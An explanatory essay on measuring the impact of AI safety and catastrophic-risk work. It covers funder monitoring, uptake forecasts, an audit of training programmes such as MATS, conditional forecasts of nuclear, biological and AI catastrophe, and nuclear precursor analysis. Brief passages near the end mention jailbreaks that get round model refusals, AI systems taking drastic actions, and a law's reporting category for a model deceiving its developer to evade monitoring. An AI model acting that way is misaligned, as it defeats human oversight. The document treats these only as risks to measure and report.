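For AI policy, Lewars suggests checking whether a bill borrows language from a group's publications and whether lawmakers credit the group, and phoning congressional staff to ask about it. He is less impressed by counts of people placed in government jobs. He recalls an organisation reporting that one of its placements had written the memo to the US National Security Council on an AI safety decision. About a week before that report, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite.

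Someone who had done this monitoring inside a charity objected that it takes longer than the half day Lewars allows, especially when several funders want different indicators. Lewars agreed that funders should share indicators, and said that reporting on the climate plan would take less than ten minutes. He also concedes that monitoring can't settle disputes over whether a goal is good, such as whether slowing AI down would help.

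### Forecasting whether anyone will use the work

Donors choosing between a research lab and a campaign need an indicator that fits both. In 2026 the company FutureSearch proposed uptake, meaning that a named outsider publicly takes an action that requires some commitment and relies on a project's new work. Its AI forecaster estimated the chance of uptake by the end of 2028 for each of 18 AI safety projects that were seeking money at the end of July. For the campaign group ControlAI, uptake meant 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US signing its statements. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, it meant two leading AI companies or government institutes documenting the use of those tools in official tests.

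FutureSearch made each forecast at three sizes of donation, including zero, to show donors what their money would change. ControlAI's chance of meeting its target rose from 39% with no donation to 70% with $1 million. The Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI, rose only from 78% to 81% with $171,000, since it was likely to succeed anyway. AI Safety Camp gained 10 points from $50,000, far more per dollar than ControlAI, but the comparison means little because ControlAI's target was 250 signatures and the camp's was for recognised AI safety groups or researchers to adopt two of its outputs.

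FutureSearch, which makes and sells the tool, says that uptake isn't the same as impact. The forecasts also can't be fully checked, even later, because each project will receive only one level of funding. In 2028 anyone can check whether ControlAI got its signatures and score the forecast for the amount it actually raised. But checking the 31-point gain from the donation would require seeing ControlAI both with the money and without it.

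### The audit of talent programmes

Programmes that train people for AI safety work should be easier to evaluate. They have many applicants, reject most of them, and can find out where both those they admit and those they reject end up. In September 2026 an evaluation specialist from outside the field audited 17 of these programmes, including MATS, and found that none had published a comparison with people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, one published the full cost per outcome, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Such programmes have received at least $70 million. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, says that 25% of its graduates get impactful roles within six months, but doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted.

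MATS was one of the more open organisations. In 2024 it published a survey of alumni from its first four programmes, to which 72 people, or 46%, replied. Of these, 78% said they were working on alignment or closely related research, which is about 56 of roughly 157 alumni. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were. MATS (2026) warns that a later survey, with 123 respondents, is also skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and suggests treating its results as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

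Even if everyone responded, a survey couldn't show what would have happened without MATS. In the 2024 survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, so the figure combines weak and strong beliefs that the program made the difference. And 30% said they would have attended without a stipend. The auditor argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it picks people rather than how much it helps them. That seems a fair worry, although motivation alone wouldn't have given them an experienced mentor.

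### Comparing people on either side of the line

The audit recommends a regression discontinuity design. Suppose a programme scores its applicants out of 100 and admits everyone at 70 or above. Someone with 71 is probably very similar to someone with 69, but only the first gets in. The evaluator plots a later result, such as whether each applicant works in AI safety 18 months on, against the application score. She fits one line to the people below 70 and another to those at 70 or above, and the gap between the lines at 70 is the estimated effect of admission. If 45% of those just below the cut and 60% of those just above it work in the field, admission added about 15 percentage points, a quarter of what the programme would claim if it took credit for the full 60%.

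Comparing all admitted applicants with all rejected ones would be less fair than comparing those near the cutoff, where differences in score are mostly noise. Across the full range, scores carry some information. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026) found that application data predicted with moderate success which fellows would later publish, though the samples were small.

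But few people are close to the line. By the formula used earlier for imaginary Earths, detecting a rise from 45% to 60% takes about 170 people on each side, and more once the evaluator also has to estimate the slopes. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people in a cohort, and ARENA about 30. The audit therefore suggests pooling data from several programmes, which would show whether the programmes work on average but not which ones work.

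The evaluator's choice of cutoff also matters. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (2026) describes a score that decided which 600 or so applicants for the summer 2026 cohort reached the last stage. Mentors then chose only about 120 of them. If one in ten of those just above the cutoff eventually got a place, and a place added 15 points, the jump at the cutoff would be only 1.5 points. Detecting it would take more than 17,000 people on each side. The mentors' ranked lists are more promising, because an evaluator could compare the last person who got an offer from each mentor with the first who didn't. With around 100 mentors, that gives at most about 100 pairs per cohort, roughly enough to detect a 20-point effect.

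A staff member at ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, objected that the top three participants in a course may matter more than all the others combined, and that they are never near the admissions cutoff. When another commenter also suggested that a few people might account for much of a programme's impact, the auditor answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to find a job in AI safety without the programme. Both claims could be right, and the design can't settle the matter because it estimates the effect only on borderline applicants. It also can't show whether an employer would otherwise have hired somebody equally good, in which case the programme has changed who does the job without adding a researcher. Evaluators would have to ask employers to find that out.

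### How the programmes replied

MATS replied to the audit by pointing to its surveys. It also said that its main aim is to get talented people into the field sooner, so it shouldn't be judged only on whether they would have entered eventually. The same design can test whether MATS speeds up entry, by comparing how long people on each side of the line take to find a first job.

MATS also said that Coefficient Giving has investigated its impact in detail several times without publishing the results. It suggested these investigations might be better than an outsider's, because judging AI safety work takes technical knowledge that few evaluators have. They may well be good, but other programmes can't learn from them, and a funder that reviews its own grants has the same conflict of interest that Prieto saw in staff who score their own predictions.

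Time was another concern, because MATS expects very powerful AI within a few years and its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear after a cohort ends. Its mentors are volunteers who want the strongest fellows, so admitting people by lottery could drive mentors away. These are serious reasons not to run a randomised trial, but much weaker reasons not to study past applicants. The programmes already have those applicants' scores and can often find their jobs from public information, although they would need consent or another legal basis for using the scores.

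Finally, MATS warned that near-term proxies might be highly misleading. Researchers still disagree about whether training models on human ratings of their answers has made AI safer or more dangerous, so a programme that sent many people into that work could have done good or harm. But this doubt applies just as much to the placement rates that programmes already advertise. A comparison group would at least show whether a programme changes what people do, and a programme that doesn't can't change the risk through them. After the audit appeared, ML4Good published its own impact assessment, which included a survey response rate and a full cost per outcome, and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

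## The view that forecasts of catastrophe can replace outcomes

The last row of the think tank's plan was a guess at the testing law's effect on the risk of extinction. Some researchers want to replace such guesses with forecasts from many people who either know the subject or have a good record of predicting other things.

They ask each forecaster for the probability of the catastrophe, and then ask again supposing that some policy is in place. The second answer is a conditional forecast, a probability for one event given that another occurs. They also ask how likely governments are to adopt the policy, with and without a grant to campaign for it. Write p for the probability of the catastrophe, r for the relative risk (the probability with the policy divided by the probability without it), and a₀ and a₁ for the chances of adoption without and with the grant. The grant then lowers the probability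 of catastrophe by

p × (1 − r) × (a₁ − a₀)

The forum commenter who credited a campaign with 400 microdooms did much the same sum, but made up all the numbers alone.

### Forecasts of nuclear war

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) collected all the numbers needed for this calculation. The researchers, mainly from the Forecasting Research Institute, had funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). They asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that, before 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%.

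A second survey covered policies, and participants clearly favoured two. One was a crisis communications network, a secure system that would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk directly. The other was a set of failsafe reviews, in which each state would search its own systems for ways that a false alarm, a malfunction or a human error could lead to a launch. Participants estimated how much each policy would change the risk. They also estimated the chance that governments would adopt it, first as things stood and then if a nonprofit got $500 million to work for its adoption.

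For the network, the expert medians give 0.05 × 0.25 × (0.25 − 0.15) = 0.00125, or 0.125 percentage points. The same sum for both policies and both groups gives:

| Policy | Group | Cut in risk | Chance of adoption, without and with $500 million | Gain from the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis network | Experts | 25% | 15%, 25% | 0.125 points |
| Crisis network | Superforecasters | 15% | 10%, 18% | 0.012 points |
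| Failsafe reviews | Experts | 20% | 15%, 30% | 0.15 points |
| Failsafe reviews | Superforecasters | 10% | 7%, 10% | 0.003 points |

The experts' figure for the network is about ten times the superforecasters'. Most of that gap comes from the baseline risk, on which the two groups differ by a factor of five. They differ much less on the effects of the network and of the money. A funder choosing between two nuclear policies can ignore the baseline, since it multiplies both, but she needs it to compare a nuclear grant with an AI grant. Even the choice between these two policies depends on whom she believes, because the expert medians slightly favour the reviews, while the superforecaster medians strongly favour the network.

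These products are only illustrative, because multiplying the median answers to two questions may not give the median of the experts' individual products. Suppose three experts put the risk at 1%, 5% and 20%, and expect the network to cut it by a half, a quarter and nothing, respectively. Multiplying the medians gives a cut of 1.25 percentage points, but the experts' own answers imply cuts of 0.5, 1.25 and 0 points, with a median of 0.5.

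Something like this happened in the real data. When Williams and colleagues worked out each expert's cut in percentage points, the median for the network was 0.85, not 1.25. The chance of adoption also rose less than the medians suggest. Going from 15% to 25% multiplies the chance by about 1.7, but the median expert's own multiplier was 1.4, which would take 15% only to 21%. With both corrections the gain falls from 0.125 points to about 0.05. (Even this multiplies medians. The proper method is to calculate the gain for each person first and summarise afterwards.)

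Summary figures also leave out how widely the forecasts varied. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from a cut of 0.02 points to one of 4.4 points. Some participants, 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters, thought that ending the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons would raise the risk rather than lower it, for instance by weakening deterrence.

Williams and colleagues advise against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, for example by dividing these gains by the $500 million. A nuclear war could kill far more than 10 million people, and preventing the largest wars probably accounts for much of a policy's value. A policy that prevents small exchanges could get the same score on their question as one that prevents a nuclear winter.

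### Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

Forecasters can also estimate risks on the assumption that AI has reached some level of ability. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025) reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 strong generalist forecasters. Participants estimated how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They gave a baseline estimate, then one for each of thirteen scenarios in which large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, had gained a particular skill.

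The median expert's baseline was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median was 1.25% in a scenario where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. Adding two safeguards to that scenario lowered the median to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. AI companies would keep their most advanced models private and protect them against "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

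Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030. Working with the biosecurity group SecureBio, the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably reached a second of the listed abilities too. An expert who stood by her earlier answers should therefore have raised her estimate from 0.3% to about 1.5%. Conditional forecasts can partly replace outcome feedback because, although nobody has seen the epidemic, the forecaster said beforehand how much an observable event would change her estimate, and that event has occurred.

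A later experiment moved forecasters the other way. The nonprofit Active Site randomly gave some of 153 laboratory novices access to AI models from mid-2025, and the rest only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2% of the AI group finished the three core tasks, against 6.6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed. After learning the result, forecasters lowered their median estimate for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat in 2026 found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

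AI did better than expected on the written test and worse than expected at helping people in the laboratory. A funder who had decided to track only the written test would have become more worried, while one who had decided to track only the laboratory results would have become less worried. The choice of what to track can therefore matter as much as the forecasts.

### Finding the events worth watching

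In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to make that choice systematically for human extinction from AI. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change the estimate a lot. Interviewees could also assume that one event had happened and name others that would matter after it, so the answers branch like a tree.

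The researchers turned these answers into 75 questions precise enough for anyone to settle later. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have taken any of several drastic actions, such as freezing assets that affect at least 1% of the population for over a year. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and the chance of extinction if it happened and if it didn't.

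The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which here means how much a forecaster expects the answer to move her belief. One simple way to measure this is

q × |x₁ − x| + (1 − q) × |x₀ − x|

where q is the probability of the event, x is her current estimate of the chance of extinction, and x₁ and x₀ are what the estimate would become if the event happened or didn't. Suppose x is 1%, and a 10% likely event would raise it to 5.5%, while its absence would lower it to 0.5%. She expects to move by 0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 percentage points. Now take an event that would raise her estimate to 50% but has only a one-in-10,000 chance of happening. Its value is about 0.01 points. It would be far more alarming if it occurred, but it almost certainly won't, so she learns very little by watching for it.

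McCaslin and colleagues standardise their scores as a percentage of the maximum possible. They compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most users on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that can be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time if the two sets were equally informative.

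This result is promising, but the sample was very small. All eight superforecasters were also relatively sceptical about AI risk, and they made some of their forecasts very quickly. The popular questions were fairly easy to beat, since people on those platforms pick questions that interest them, and few are trying to learn about extinction. The best question in the comparison, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and the response being ineffectual, scored only 6.3% of the maximum, and the best popular question scored 0.28%.

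Near-term events may also do little to settle the argument between people who are worried about AI and people who aren't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with both groups, whose forecasts of existential catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart. The researchers expected the answer to one of the best short-term questions to narrow that gap by about one point.

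### Forecasts about AI policy

The large forecasting platform Metaculus applied the method to AI policies in a two-day workshop in 2023, held with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. About 20 people took part, and each question had only five or six forecasters. One policy would restrict how programs call on AI models, to stop AI agents from repeatedly improving the software that runs them. The median forecast was a 7% chance that the policy would be adopted by 2027. The median forecast for such self-improvement was 90% without the policy and 67% with it.

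Suppose a campaign could raise the policy's chances from 7% to 14%. By the usual calculation, it would cut the probability of self-improvement by 0.23 × 0.07, or about 1.6 percentage points. That would be a very large effect if self-improvement were itself the catastrophe, but it is only a step that might lead to one, and the workshop's figures don't include the probability that it would. A funder would have to supply that number herself, as she did with the testing law.

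Forecasters have addressed the catastrophe itself through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe it as a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts every month. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

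| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts put the risk at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 without assuming anything about progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

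To combine the two rows, a funder needs to know how likely each kind of progress is. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) pointed out that the survey had actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

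Differences in definition can be just as misleading. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes another survey, in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts still put five kinds above 10% even assuming that people took pragmatic steps to reduce the risks. One of the five was inequality and unemployment, so these experts were clearly using a much broader definition of catastrophe than LEAP's, and a funder can't compare their 10% with LEAP's 0.3%. She also can't tell from their answers which of the steps to pay for, because the experts judged the steps as a bundle.

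Surveys like these are slow and expensive, and AI may soon make them cheap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard on which several AI models forecast the risk of catastrophes every week, and how that risk would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. He lists conditional forecasts first among the things they have not yet shown they can do.

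### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

By LEAP's figures, the risk by 2100 is eight percentage points lower if progress is slow. A campaign that slowed AI down would not necessarily lower the risk by that much, because progress could be slow for many reasons. The technology might hit an obstacle, governments might impose limits, or a war might destroy the factories that make AI chips. These worlds differ in much more than the speed of AI, and the experts' answer reflects whichever mix of them they had in mind.

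Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* gives an example from the war in Ukraine. In 2022, people on a forecasting site gave an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over any part of Ukraine. The implied chance if NATO didn't was 5.4%. A no-fly zone might have led to air battles and then to escalation. But declaring one might also have revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to provoke Russia in other ways, so the forecasts could have been exactly right even if the no-fly zone itself did nothing to raise the risk.

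The same thing can make a useless AI law look valuable. Suppose the world is equally likely to be cautious, with a 2% risk of catastrophe, or reckless, with a 10% risk. The testing law passes in 80% of cautious worlds and 20% of reckless ones, and has no effect in either. An accurate forecaster would then say:

- risk if the law passes: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%
- risk if it fails: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%

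The law seems to remove more than half the risk, when all it does is show which world we are in.

The same error can also make a helpful law look harmful. Participants in the Metaculus workshop thought the US was three times as likely to limit the computing power used to train AI by 2025 if a moderate AI disaster happened first (30% against 10%). Suppose that dangerous and calm worlds are equally common, and that the testing law likewise passes in 30% of dangerous worlds and 10% of calm ones. This time the law cuts the risk by a fifth wherever it passes, from 10% to 8% in dangerous worlds and from 2% to 1.6% in calm ones. An accurate forecaster would still put the risk at 6.4% if the law passes and 5.5% if it doesn't, because the law passes more often in dangerous worlds. A funder who took the difference as the law's effect would oppose the law, even though it lowers the risk in both kinds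 of world.

Statisticians write P(catastrophe | law) for the probability in worlds where the law passes, and P(catastrophe | do(law)) for the probability if someone made it pass and changed nothing else. The funder needs the second for her calculation. If she uses the first, her answer will be wrong whenever something else affects both whether the law passes and the risk of catastrophe.

### Asking a better question

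The simplest remedy is to tell forecasters what to leave out. In the nuclear study, Williams and colleagues asked participants to count only the causal effects of a policy. In their example, an arms control agreement between the US and Russia might lower the risk by reducing the number of weapons, and it might also be a sign that relations had improved. Participants were to count the effect of having fewer weapons and ignore what the agreement suggested about relations. This instruction makes the study's figures much more useful to a funder than those from LEAP's two scenarios, although nobody can be sure that participants managed to follow it.

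The instruction wouldn't work in a betting market. Bets pay out according to what happens, so a trader who ignored the evidence from a treaty that catastrophe is less likely would lose money to one who used it.

Researchers can also change the condition. They can ask about catastrophes that begin after the vote on a law, so that a disaster can't be the reason the law passed. Dynomight warns that this doesn't rule out hidden factors that cause both the law and the catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested betting markets that count only if an election is nearly tied, since chance then largely decides who wins. A survey could use the same idea: "Suppose the testing law passes by one vote. What is the risk of catastrophe by 2050? Suppose instead that it fails by one vote." The two worlds should be almost identical up to the count, though a country that splits so evenly may be unusual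 in other ways.

A researcher can also ask forecasters about each background separately. In the example with dangerous and calm worlds, a forecaster would put the risk in dangerous worlds at 8% with the law and 10% without it, and in calm worlds at 1.6% with the law and 2% without it. The law's benefit would then be obvious. But the researcher has to know which backgrounds matter before she writes the questions.

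Choosing at random removes the problem, because the result of a coin toss doesn't depend on the conditions that affect the outcome. Dynomight suggests announcing that you will roll a twenty-sided die, choose by coin toss if it lands on one particular number, and choose freely otherwise. Bets count only if the coin is tossed. No legislature will pass laws this way, but a foundation could use the method for borderline grants and ask forecasters to predict a milestone such as the introduction of a bill.

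In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson argues that decision-makers can usually avoid the bias without randomizing their decisions. He says the bias arises when the decision depends on information that comes out after forecasters have committed themselves. He proposes letting people who know what the decision-maker knows take part, and announcing the timing so that they can forecast just before the decision. A funder could follow this advice by asking for forecasts conditional on her own grant. If the forecasters have read everything she has read, they learn nothing new about the world from her decision to pay. She can't do the same for the law, because legislators will respond to events that haven't happened yet.

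Even well-worded forecasts are hard to check. Nobody can grade the forecast for the condition that didn't occur, as with FutureSearch's forecasts for different sizes of donation. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) also describes this limit. For extinction, the forecast for the condition that did occur is almost as hard to grade, so a funder has to rely on how well the forecasters did on other questions. The instruction to count only causal effects makes checking harder still. If the US and Russia sign a treaty and peace holds, no one can observe how much of the peace came from having fewer weapons and how much from the better relations that made the treaty possible.

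## The view that smaller failures supply the missing feedback

Nuclear engineers also need to know the risk of a disaster that almost never happens, and they estimate it partly from smaller failures that happen every year. They call an event a precursor if it completes part of a path to disaster. A near miss is a precursor that completes most of the path.

The tsunami that wrecked Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011 also flooded the neighbouring Daini plant. Three reactors at Daiichi melted down. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) recounts that one of four outside power lines survived at Daini and the operators prevented a meltdown. A precursor analyst can learn from Daini, which a count of meltdowns would leave out, by estimating how likely a meltdown was given everything that had already gone wrong.

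### How the American programme works

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied how close American reactors have come to a serious accident. A committee had recommended in 1978 that it analyse potentially serious events as they occurred. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and that summer the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, writes that people wanted to know how close other plants had already come to such an accident. Analysts found 169 precursors in about 19,400 reports that operators had filed between 1969 and 1979.

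For each event, an analyst uses an event tree, a diagram that starts with a mishap and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. Every branch has a probability, and some paths end in damage to the reactor core. If a safeguard failed during the event, the analyst sets its probability of failure to 1. If it worked, she keeps its usual probability of failure, because it might have failed on another day. She then multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the results for the paths that end in core damage to get the conditional core damage probability.

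Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid. The reactor still needs power for cooling, and the core suffers damage only if three more things go wrong (the numbers are invented):

- both emergency generators fail to start (1 in 100)
- the crew can't get either of them going (1 in 10)
- the grid stays down for too long (1 in 10)

If the generators start normally, the event gets a probability of 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001. If both fail, it gets 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, even if the crew starts one ten minutes later and nothing is harmed. In a real case in 1996, the Catawba plant lost outside power when a transformer shorted out during a storm, and a faulty breaker then kept one emergency generator disconnected for almost two and a half hours. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 2 in 1,000.

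Some of the probabilities come from operating records and some from judgement. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497 "Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents"* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) reports that analysts in the first study assumed a 90% chance of a quick repair if the crew could easily fix the fault from the control room, and 50% if somebody had to go to the equipment.

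Analysts also study faults that caused no mishap. If a generator fails a routine test and turns out to have been broken for three months, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage over those months. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the threshold for a precursor at one in a million, with a higher one for some reactor shutdowns, and calls an event "significant" at one in 1,000.

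The most serious precursor on the NRC's list is a fire at Browns Ferry in 1975. An engineer looking for air leaks with a candle started the fire, which disabled all the emergency core cooling for one reactor. The NRC puts the chance of core damage at 40%. At Rancho Seco in 1978, instruments lost power and misled the operators while the steam generators boiled dry, with a 30% chance of core damage. The latest significant precursor, from 2002, is a combination of faults at Davis-Besse that included a leaking and damaged reactor lid, with a 0.6% chance. Three Mile Island isn't on the list because its core melted.

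### From single events to a rate

Adding up the probabilities and dividing by the years of operation gives an estimated rate of core damage. Suppose that in 1,000 reactor-years (say, 100 reactors running for ten years) there are twenty power cuts in which the generators start and one in which both fail. The sum is

20 × 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.012

and dividing by 1,000 gives 1.2 in 100,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, a country with 100 reactors would wait more than 800 years on average for a meltdown, so the precursors have supplied an estimate that nobody could get by waiting.

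But one event contributes 83% of the total. If such events occur once in 1,000 reactor-years on average, there is a 37% chance of seeing none in that time and a 26% chance of seeing two or more. The estimate would be 2 in a million with none and 22 in a million with two, even though the plants were equally safe in both cases.

The real data are almost as lopsided. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. The NRC found no significant trend in that total, but with so much of it coming from two events, the underlying risk could have changed a lot in either direction without producing one. It concludes that its oversight remains effective based on the frequency of precursors, which hasn't risen significantly either.

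### Judging a safety rule

A regulator could use these rates to test whether a safety rule works. Suppose it orders plants to maintain their generators better, and the next 1,000 reactor-years bring twenty ordinary power cuts and no double failure. The estimated rate falls from 12 in a million to 2 in a million. This drop is weak evidence that the rule worked, because there was a 37% chance of seeing no double failure even if the rule did nothing.

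The analyst might also reduce the probability that both generators fail from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500, because she expects the maintenance to help. The estimate then falls to 0.4 in a million, but she has assumed the extra improvement rather than observed it. She would do better to count generator failures. If generators failed 20 routine tests before the rule and 10 afterwards, out of the same number of tests, chance alone would produce a drop that large only about 5% of the time.

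A comparison of rates over time can be right even when the rates are wrong. If every probability is ten times too high before and after the rule, the ratio between the two rates is still correct. Wheatley and colleagues similarly think that the models behind these probabilities are better for comparing designs than for measuring the overall risk.

The biggest real test came when American plants had to make changes after Three Mile Island. Sattison gives an estimated rate of 2.3 in 1,000 per reactor-year for 1969–79 and 0.16 in 1,000 for 1980–81, a fourteenfold fall. However, splitting the record at an accident guarantees that the earlier period will look bad. Sattison also warns against reading overall trends from the programme's reports, because its models and rules for selecting events changed so often. The NRC acknowledges that its simpler early calculations may have exaggerated some events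 and that its early screening probably missed many minor ones.

The list of significant precursors is more convincing. It has 40 events from the 1970s, 12 from the 1980s, three from the 1990s and only one since then. Changes in method are unlikely to explain the whole decline. American reactors almost certainly became much safer, though we can't tell from the list which of the many changes made them safer.

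### Double counting and missing paths

Simply adding the probabilities gives too high a total. If there are 100 power cuts and both generators fail in one of them, as the model predicts, the sum is 99 × 0.0001 + 0.01, or about 0.02. But each power cut began with a 0.0001 chance of ending in core damage, so the correct total is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The sum is about twice as high because it includes the chance of generator failure in the 99 ordinary power cuts and then also counts the actual failure in the other one.

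The earlier example had only 21 power cuts, for which the right answer would be 0.0021 if the model is correct. The sum of 0.012 is almost six times that. One double failure isn't enough to tell whether the plants were unlucky or their generators are less reliable than the model assumes. Under the model, there was a 19% chance of at least one double failure. If the generators are less reliable, the higher figure may be closer to the truth.

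Statisticians have proposed corrections. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares the simple sum with three alternatives. Wheatley and colleagues point to a related error. The NRC gives Three Mile Island a probability of 1 because the core melted, but a stuck valve might close in time if the same situation arose again. That one accident accounts for almost half of their estimated US rate since reactors began operating there.

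Other errors make the estimate too low. An event tree includes only the paths that somebody thought of, and Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models missed 30% of American precursors of any importance between 2000 and 2010. Safeguards may also fail together, as Butler and Finelli warned about backup computers. For example, a storm that brings down the power lines can also flood the generators.

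A precursor also becomes a worse guide to the future once engineers learn from it and fix the fault. Basin and colleagues therefore treat the first study's rate as a rough indicator of the industry's past performance and advise against using it to predict accidents.

### Close calls with nuclear weapons

Analysts have tried to estimate the risk of accidental nuclear war in a similar way. In November 1979, a training exercise got into the live US warning system, and screens showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. To treat this as a precursor, an analyst must estimate the chance that officers would have believed the alarm and the chance that leaders would then have launched missiles before anyone corrected the mistake. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler built such a model in 2013. Public records helped them estimate how often false alarms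 occur, but no leader has ever launched nuclear missiles in response to one, so they could not calculate the chance of a launch from past cases.

Even people who lived through the same close call disagree about how dangerous it was. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras 2019) compares two estimates of the danger during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy thought the chance that the Soviets would go to war had been between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put the danger at no more than 1 in 100. If such a crisis happened once every 50 years, Kennedy's estimate would imply an annual risk of 0.7% to 1%, and Bundy's no more than 0.02%. The engineer Martin Hellman multiplied the frequency of such crises by the chance that one would lead to the use of nuclear weapons, and got roughly 0.2% a year.

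Learning more about the crisis hasn't settled the matter. When they made their estimates, neither man knew that a Soviet submarine had come close to firing a nuclear torpedo. Scouras isn't sure that knowing would have changed their answers, because they could have imagined incidents of that kind. He thinks the evidence available today could support either figure.

Experts disagree even more when the question is broader. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar's office asked experts for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The 79 answers ran from 0 to 100%, and only 18 fell in the most common range, 1–9%. Scouras attributes the spread to a lack of knowledge and a survey that did nothing to control for bias. Nobody can rerun the Cuban missile crisis to see how often it ends in war, the way reactor analysts can test a generator hundreds of times to see how often it fails.

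### What AI would need

Precursor analysis depends on knowing the main paths to disaster, honest and nearly complete reporting, and some basis for estimating the probability of the steps that didn't happen. The reactor programme had a big advantage in reporting because the law already required operators to disclose failures of safety equipment. Sattison says compliance is virtually absolute, since the NRC has permanent inspectors at every plant and the penalties are severe.

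AI has nothing comparable yet. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, contains more than a thousand cases of harm or near harm, mostly from news stories. A rise in recorded cases could mean that AI is becoming more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention. Outsiders also can't calculate a failure rate from the database, because they don't know how many times AI companies' models ran without trouble. It is still useful for finding kinds of failure that nobody had thought of.

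California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth is much closer to a precursor. It covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The reports are confidential, and the state's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027.

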